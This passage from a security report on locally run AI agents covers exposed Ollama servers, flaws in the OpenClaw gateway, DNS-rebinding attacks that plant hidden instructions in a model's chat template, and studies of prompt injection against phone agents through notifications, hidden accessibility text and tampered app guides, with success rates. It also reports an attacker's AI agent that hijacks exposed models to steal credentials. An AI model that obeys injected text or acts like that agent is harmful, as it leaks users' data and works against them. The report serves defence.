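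Cowork similarly keeps the main credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a single-session token with fewer rights. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's other logins.

The drawback is that one program, the proxy, now holds all the credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to hold API keys and pass requests to different models. Attackers who exploited exposed gateways collected credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. On the laptop, only the sandbox should be able to reach the proxy, and the proxy should hold only the credentials the agent's jobs require.

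### Servers that listen without a password

An inference server listens on a port, a numbered point where a program accepts connections. The address it listens on determines who can reach it. If it listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same computer can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through every network the computer is on, including the home Wi-Fi.

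Ollama listens only on loopback by default, and its local interface requires no login. This is reasonable on a computer with one user, but it becomes dangerous when the user opens the port so that a phone, a second computer or a container can reach the model. Anyone who can connect can then run the models, download new ones or create altered copies.

Users can expose the port by accident when they run Ollama in Docker. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the example command in Ollama's Docker guide makes the port reachable from other machines by default, and that Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall. Publishing the port as `127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead of `11434:11434` fixes this. Before Docker 28.0.0, computers on the same local network could sometimes still connect, so Docker also needs to be up to date.

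A home router normally blocks incoming connections from the internet unless the owner has set up port forwarding. The example laptop is therefore mainly at risk from other devices on its network, which in a café could include every customer's device.

### How many Ollama servers are exposed

In the latest count, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on November 10, 2026, and found 7,675 open Ollama servers. Cornelißen reports that Germany had the most, with 1,306, followed by China and the United States. Rapid7 read each server's list of models but did not send the models any requests.

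Earlier counts vary widely. In April 2026, insecurestack found more than 25,000 servers for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* by searching Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The security group Cisco Talos had found 1,139 with the same search in September 2025. Better detection by Shodan probably explains part of the increase. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* repeated the security company Cyera's estimate of over 300,000.

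SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found a total of 175,108 unique hosts over 293 days, not all of them open at the same time. More than a third appeared in only one observation, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. A home connection may also count more than once if its address changes.

Rapid7's lower figure doesn't prove that exposure has fallen, because the methods differ too much. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also notes Rapid7's warning that such statistics should exclude likely decoys, which researchers set up to attract attackers. The most recent estimate of the number of servers open on a given day is 7,675, but the true number could be several times higher.

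Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services of various kinds, only 2% of which required a login.

SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts it studied offered tool calling, and it ranks the ability to execute privileged operations as the most serious risk. This ranking probably overstates the danger from the server alone, because a stranger who connects to the server doesn't automatically reach a harness that carries out tool calls.

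### What strangers do with an open server

Rapid7 found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, someone had left a model whose name served as a marker, sometimes including the server's address. Other servers held models downloaded from unfamiliar addresses. When a server downloads such a model, the owner of the address learns that the server accepts commands from outsiders and can connect to the internet.

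The most worrying traces were on 55 servers, where model names contained encoded paths to password files, cloud settings or other private data. These traces resemble an attack on a bug that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 could not determine whether any of the attempts succeeded.

Strangers may also cost the owner money. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs on Ollama's paid cloud service. If the server is signed in to an account, anyone who can reach it could use that account without exploiting a bug, though Rapid7 found no proof that anyone had done so.

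Attackers find new servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys imitating Ollama and two other programs. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only collected information, such as lists of models, and only about 6% of the addresses were used to try to generate text with a model. Some attackers now automate the takeover as well. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that seizes exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

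An open port is riskier when the server runs old software. Ollama versions before 0.17.1 had a bug that let anyone who could reach the server use a malformed model file to read parts of its memory, which may contain sensitive data. Updating fixes that bug but doesn't add a login. Users who need remote access should put the server behind a VPN (a private encrypted network) or a proxy that requires a password. The nginx example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests and doesn't require a password.

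Rapid7 advises users who find an unfamiliar model on a server that was open to treat the server as compromised. That means saving the logs, changing any passwords the server could read and reinstalling the server, not just deleting the model.

### How a web page reaches the user's own machine

Listening on loopback keeps other computers from connecting directly to a local server, but a page from a hostile site can make the laptop's own browser contact it. Browsers normally stop a page from reading another site's replies, but they don't apply that rule to WebSockets, connections that let a page and a server exchange messages continuously. The local server therefore has to check which site a WebSocket request came from.

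OpenClaw's gateway is the long-running process that connects the harness to messaging apps and to a control page in the browser. In early versions, the link that opened the control page could specify a gateway address. The page connected to that address without the user's confirmation and sent it the user's saved access token. An attacker could therefore use a malicious link to steal the token and take control of the user's gateway.

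The sandbox didn't protect against CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that an attacker could change the sandbox settings and tool rules, then run commands on the machine. Listening only on loopback didn't prevent the attack, because the victim's browser made the connection. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and says it affects versions before 2026.1.29. OpenClaw has fixed it, so an updated laptop isn't vulnerable. In general, a control page should ask the user before sending a token to a new address, and a server should refuse connections from unknown sites.

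A web page could also reach an Ollama server used by NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper for OpenClaw. On Windows, NemoClaw could isolate OpenClaw while Ollama ran on the host and listened on more than the loopback address. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this setup with DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first resolves to the attacker's server and later to the user's machine. The browser treats both as the same site, so it lets the page read Ollama's replies.

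*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that Ollama's check on the origin of requests failed once Ollama listened beyond loopback. A malicious web page could then use DNS rebinding to rewrite a model's chat template without breaking the sandbox, adding hidden instructions to every later conversation, as a tampered model file can. A server can prevent DNS rebinding by rejecting requests addressed to a site name it doesn't recognize, and requiring a password would stop the page from changing the model.

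OpenClaw's gateway also displays small pages whose content and code the agent writes. A hostile e-mail could influence that code, which runs in the parent's browser, outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* tells users to treat these pages as untrusted and keep them separate from pages with special rights.

### Which addresses OpenClaw listens on

Guides disagree about whether OpenClaw's gateway is open to the network by default. OpenClaw's own documentation says that the gateway listens only on loopback on an ordinary computer. If no setting specifies where it should listen and OpenClaw detects that it is running in a container, it listens on all interfaces (0.0.0.0) instead. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, an unofficial guide from February 2026, says that the gateway listens on all interfaces by default.

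The official documentation is more authoritative, so the unofficial guide is wrong about an ordinary installation, though the exception for containers may explain its error. Another unofficial guide, *Network Security*, lists 0.0.0.0 as a last resort even for the loopback setting, but it also describes a check that stops the gateway from starting if it falls back to that address.

Inside a container, 0.0.0.0 refers to the container's own networks. As with Ollama, how the user publishes the port determines whether the family's other devices can connect. OpenClaw also requires a token, a password or a trusted login proxy when the gateway listens beyond loopback, according to OpenClaw's *Network*. This gives a container user some protection that an open Ollama server lacks, but the user should still publish the port only to the host's loopback address.

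### What remains open on the laptop

Suppose the parent runs OpenClaw in a container, keeps Ollama on the host and shares a folder of school documents. Each opening has a fix, but none closes completely as long as the agent needs it:

| Opening | Fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Documents folder | Share a copy and check the result | The script can damage the copy or leave a hostile file for the parent to open |
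| Memory, skills and settings | Make them read-only during jobs that read outside text | Hostile notes saved earlier |
| Internet access | Allow only the mail server and Telegram, through a proxy | The agent can put private text in messages to permitted recipients |
| Mail and Telegram credentials | Keep them in a proxy that limits their use | Hostile code can make permitted requests during the job |
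| Ollama's port | Keep it on loopback, with a bridge for the container that passes only chat requests | The agent can use the model, and other programs on the laptop can also change it |
| OpenClaw's gateway | Keep it up to date, on loopback and with a token | New bugs, and anyone who obtains the token |

If the bridge forwards every request, code in the container can use Ollama to create a model with hostile instructions in its chat template, and those instructions will remain after the container is deleted. A short rule that forwards only chat requests prevents this without affecting the agent's normal work.

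The homework reminder has to read private mail and send a message, so the proxy should allow Telegram messages only to the parent's own chat. The reminder doesn't need the documents folder or general web access.

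## Agents on phones and small devices

Android and iOS already put every app in its own sandbox, so the mail app can't open the bank app's files. The parent gets this isolation by default when running the homework reminder on a phone, but has to set it up on the laptop.

An agent that reads the screen and taps for the user crosses the boundaries between apps by design. It reads the school's message in the parent's mail app and types the reminder into Telegram, and it can open the bank app the same way. A single permission to see and control the screen therefore lets the agent read and act in many apps. An attacker may be able to exploit that access with a sentence on the screen, without breaking into any of the apps.

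### How text on a phone reaches the agent

Some phone agents work from screenshots. Others rely mainly on Android's accessibility interface, which screen readers use to describe apps to blind people. The interface provides an accessibility tree, a structured list of an app's buttons, fields and text. The harness adds this tree to the prompt on each turn, and the model uses tool calls to take actions such as tapping a button.

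The agent receives the phone's accessibility tree as a tool result, so a notification, web page or calendar entry can carry an injection into the prompt. An app can also put text in the tree without displaying it, so someone watching the phone would not see a hostile instruction placed there. A harness can't simply discard all invisible text, because some of it has legitimate uses, such as naming a button that shows only an icon.

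### The accessibility study

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested two phone harnesses, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. Each run began with an ordinary request, such as summarizing a grocery list. The standard injection was an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the installed version of Android) and include it in the answer. The number is harmless, but to get it the agent has to leave the app it was asked to use.

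The models were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, both far too large for the Samsung phones in the test. The harnesses ran on a PC connected to the phone and reached the models through a standard interface. The paper doesn't say whether the models ran on the researchers' own hardware or on a hosted service. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Where the injection was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
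|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Window over the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Window from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden text in the tree | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar entry | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Saved app guide | 100% | 100% | – | – |
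| Average | 82% | 54% | 75% | 15% |

Most MobileRun figures come from 20 runs, but each Mobile-Use figure comes from 5, so a single run changes a Mobile-Use figure by 20 percentage points. Some state carried over between runs despite attempts to reset the phones, which may have made later attacks easier.

With Qwen in MobileRun, injections in the material the agent had to read worked much better than notifications and windows. Some of these injections were also hard to recognize as attacks. For instance, the grocery list included the build number as its last item, which a model could reasonably take as part of what the user wanted summarized.

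MobileRun's saved guide tells the agent how to operate a particular app. An attack that altered the guide to give the agent a different goal, such as sending out private information, worked in all 20 runs across the two models. The altered guide resembles a hostile skill, and the attacker first needs a way to change it.

The success rates leave out attacks that the agent started but didn't finish. With Qwen in Mobile-Use, 15% of attacks succeeded, but the agent took at least one step toward the attacker's goal in 27.5% of runs. If the goal needs only one tap, such as accepting a request, the first step completes the attack.

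Giving Gemma screenshots as well as the tree lowered its average from 89% to 62% in MobileRun's mode with a separate planning step, but raised it from 85% to 90% in the direct mode. Gemma also followed the hidden text in all ten runs with screenshots, although the screenshots didn't show that text.

### Proposed fixes

Deivasigamani and colleagues propose that the harness record which app each piece of text came from and whether the user could see it. Text from an app should not add steps to the plan unless the user has authorized it as a source of instructions. The harness should also check any move to another app against the original request and compare the tree with a screenshot to find hidden text. They haven't tested these fixes across their benchmark.

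The check on moves between apps looks the most useful for a small model, because code can enforce it. A rule that limits the agent to the notes app would have stopped the grocery-list attack regardless of the model's output. It wouldn't stop an injection that stays within one app, such as a message containing an instruction to reply with the contents of earlier messages.

### A small model on the same kind of task

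In *MobileProbe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open model built for operating phones, with Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro. They call GUI-Owl an on-device model, but they tested it on emulated phones and don't report running it on a real one. Each of their 83 attacks used either text in ordinary content, such as a message, or a fake dialog in a tampered app.

| | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
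|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 26.5% | 54.6% |
| Attack success, fixed templates | 34.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success, adaptive attacker | 85.1% | 85.1% |

With fixed templates, attacks succeeded five times as often against the small model, GUI-Owl, as against Gemini. This may overstate the gap, because some attacks only try to make the user's task fail, and GUI-Owl usually fails even without an attack. The fake dialogs avoid this problem because they count as successful only if the agent taps "Accept", which GUI-Owl did in 27.4% of cases and Gemini in 2.6%.

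The larger model's advantage disappeared when the attacker could revise each attack up to 15 times after watching the agent's response. Successful attacks on Gemini were also harder to notice, because Gemini still finished 68.1% of the tasks it could normally complete, compared with 46.4% for GUI-Owl.

A weak agent can also look safer than it is because it gets lost before it reaches an attack. When a security expert chose the location of each attack in advance, GUI-Owl never reached 22.9% of the attacks and Gemini never reached 13.3%. Jin and colleagues reduced these figures to 6.0% and 4.8% by placing the attacks along the route each agent took.

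### Hostile apps and the link to the computer

Many of the phone agents that people can install run on a PC. The harness requests a screenshot, sends it to a model and returns taps and text to the phone, usually through the Android Debug Bridge, a connection meant for developers. The user has to turn on debugging and leave it on while the agent works.

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source agents of this kind, assuming the phone already had a malicious app on it. All five were vulnerable to at least six of seven attacks. Some attacks added text that a screenshot captures but a person can't see. Others interfered with the exchange between phone and PC, for example by altering a screenshot before the harness collected it.

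A malicious app with only permission to use shared storage could combine attacks to run commands on the PC. If the parent connected the phone to the example laptop this way, such an app could endanger the laptop's files too. A better model wouldn't fix the exchange between phone and harness. Zhang and colleagues recommend authenticating their messages and keeping screenshots in memory, where other apps can't change them. The parent can also run the harness in a sandbox, turn debugging off afterward, and use a spare phone without a bank app.

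*From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) tested nine widely deployed phone agents, rather than research software, and found vulnerabilities in all of them.

### Actions that apps declare

An app can offer an agent a list of named functions, such as "create event" or "search e-mails", each with defined arguments. The agent calls a function and the app's own code carries it out. If a calendar app offers no function for deleting events, a hijacked agent can't delete one through this interface.

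A permission gate also works much better with declared functions than with taps. A call to send a message includes the recipient, which the gate can check against a list. A tap identifies only a position or a screen element, so the gate has to infer what the button does, and the app supplies the button's label.

Android's version is called AppFunctions and requires Android 16 or later. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, an app declares its functions, Android indexes them, and an agent with the right permission can find and call them. The calling agent holds this permission, which covers functions in general. The documentation doesn't describe a separate user permission for each function, so the harness would still have to limit the parent's agent to two functions.

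Declared functions don't keep hostile text away from the model. In one of Google's examples, an agent finds a recipe in an e-mail and adds the ingredients to a shopping list, so the e-mail's sender gets text into the prompt. App developers can do so too, because *AppFunctions の概要*, the Japanese edition of Google's overview, says they can add guidance on how the agent should combine functions. A dishonest app could misuse this guidance in the same way that a dishonest tool server could misuse its tool descriptions.

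### What Android and Apple allow

AppFunctions is still experimental. Google's *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described Samsung's photo gallery as an early example and reported that Gemini could already use some calendar, notes and task apps. As of May 2026, the documentation described the connection with Gemini as a private preview, and only a limited number of apps and agents could use the whole system.

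Google is developing a controlled form of screen automation for apps without declared functions. Google's *Android Computer Control* says only an assistant preloaded by the phone's manufacturer can use this automation. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, Android asks the user for permission, and the apps run on a virtual display in the background. The user can take over at any time.

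Google also restricts which apps Gemini can automate. According to Siddiqui's *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (2026), the list for the stable version of Android 17 had 114 entries on November 12, 2026. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a tampered copy doesn't qualify. That should exclude the altered apps behind Jin and colleagues' fake dialogs, but not hostile messages inside a genuine app. The list includes Slack, Teams and Outlook, although automation may not work yet in a listed app.

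Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that Gemini is designed to ask before making a purchase, and when Siddiqui had it order food, it stopped before paying. Asking before purchases protects money better than private information, because an agent can leak a message without buying anything. The same document says that defenses against prompt injection are still being developed. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* says that Android prevents automation inside work profiles, which keep an employer's apps separate from the rest of the phone.

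These protections mostly don't extend to a harness the user installs. It can't use Computer Control because it didn't come with the phone, and its access to AppFunctions is limited. Someone who wants their own small model to operate an Android phone will probably have to use the accessibility interface or a debugging link, neither of which has Android's six-app limit or certificate check.

Apple also uses declared actions. Its App Intents framework connects apps to Siri AI, and Apple gives developers schemas, which are standard descriptions of actions that Siri can recognize. As on Android, the assistant can take only the actions that an app's developer has offered, but this restriction doesn't verify that a particular request came from the user.

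### Models built into the phone

Apple and Google also supply small models as part of the operating system. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* lets apps use the on-device model without an internet connection and give it tools to call. A developer asking a question at a 2026 session with Apple engineers gave the token limit as 4,096, the same as Ollama's default on the example laptop. That limit suits a summary or a single action better than a long job.

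Google's built-in model is Gemini Nano. Li (2026), in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*, reports that Gemini Intelligence, Google's set of assistant features, requires at least the third version of Nano. It doesn't follow that Nano chooses the taps when Gemini operates an app.

The only published injection test of Apple's model, RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, describes an attack that got past both the model's training and the filters around it. The attack made the model produce text chosen by the attacker for 76 of 100 random prompts. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack and reported it to Apple in October 2025. Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, but RSAC gives no success rate for the updated versions.

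The test measured what the model wrote, not whether it misused a tool. RSAC warns that an attacker could have manipulated any data available to the affected app, such as health records in a fitness app. The phone's usual isolation between apps still limits the harm, because the model can act only through the tools its app provides. For example, hijacking the model in a recipe app wouldn't by itself expose the user's email.

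### Single-board computers and home servers

A single-board computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, can run the same harness as the laptop, but usually with less memory and a much slower processor. If the board processed 20 tokens per second, the 25,900 tokens that Qwen3.5-4B used on an average AgentDojo task would take more than 20 minutes. Many owners will therefore run the harness on the board and the model on another computer. This opens the inference server to the home network, so the server needs a password.

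These boards often run a kernel supplied by the manufacturer, which may be too old for Sandlock or lack features that other sandboxes need, so the owner should test that the sandbox works before letting the agent run unattended.

A home server may run unattended for weeks, so the harness should block any action that needs approval. A daily limit on messages and other actions also helps, because a hostile note in memory could otherwise trigger the same harmful action every hour.

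Some home agents control heaters, locks or garage doors, and restoring a file can't undo actions such as unlocking a door. Neither the phone-agent studies above nor AgentDojo tested such devices, so their attack rates are only a rough guide. The safest limits are in the device's own controller, which can reject a temperature above 22 °C even if the whole harness is compromised. Commands should also name the desired state, such as "close the garage", so that retries are safe. Repeating "press the garage button" could open the door again.
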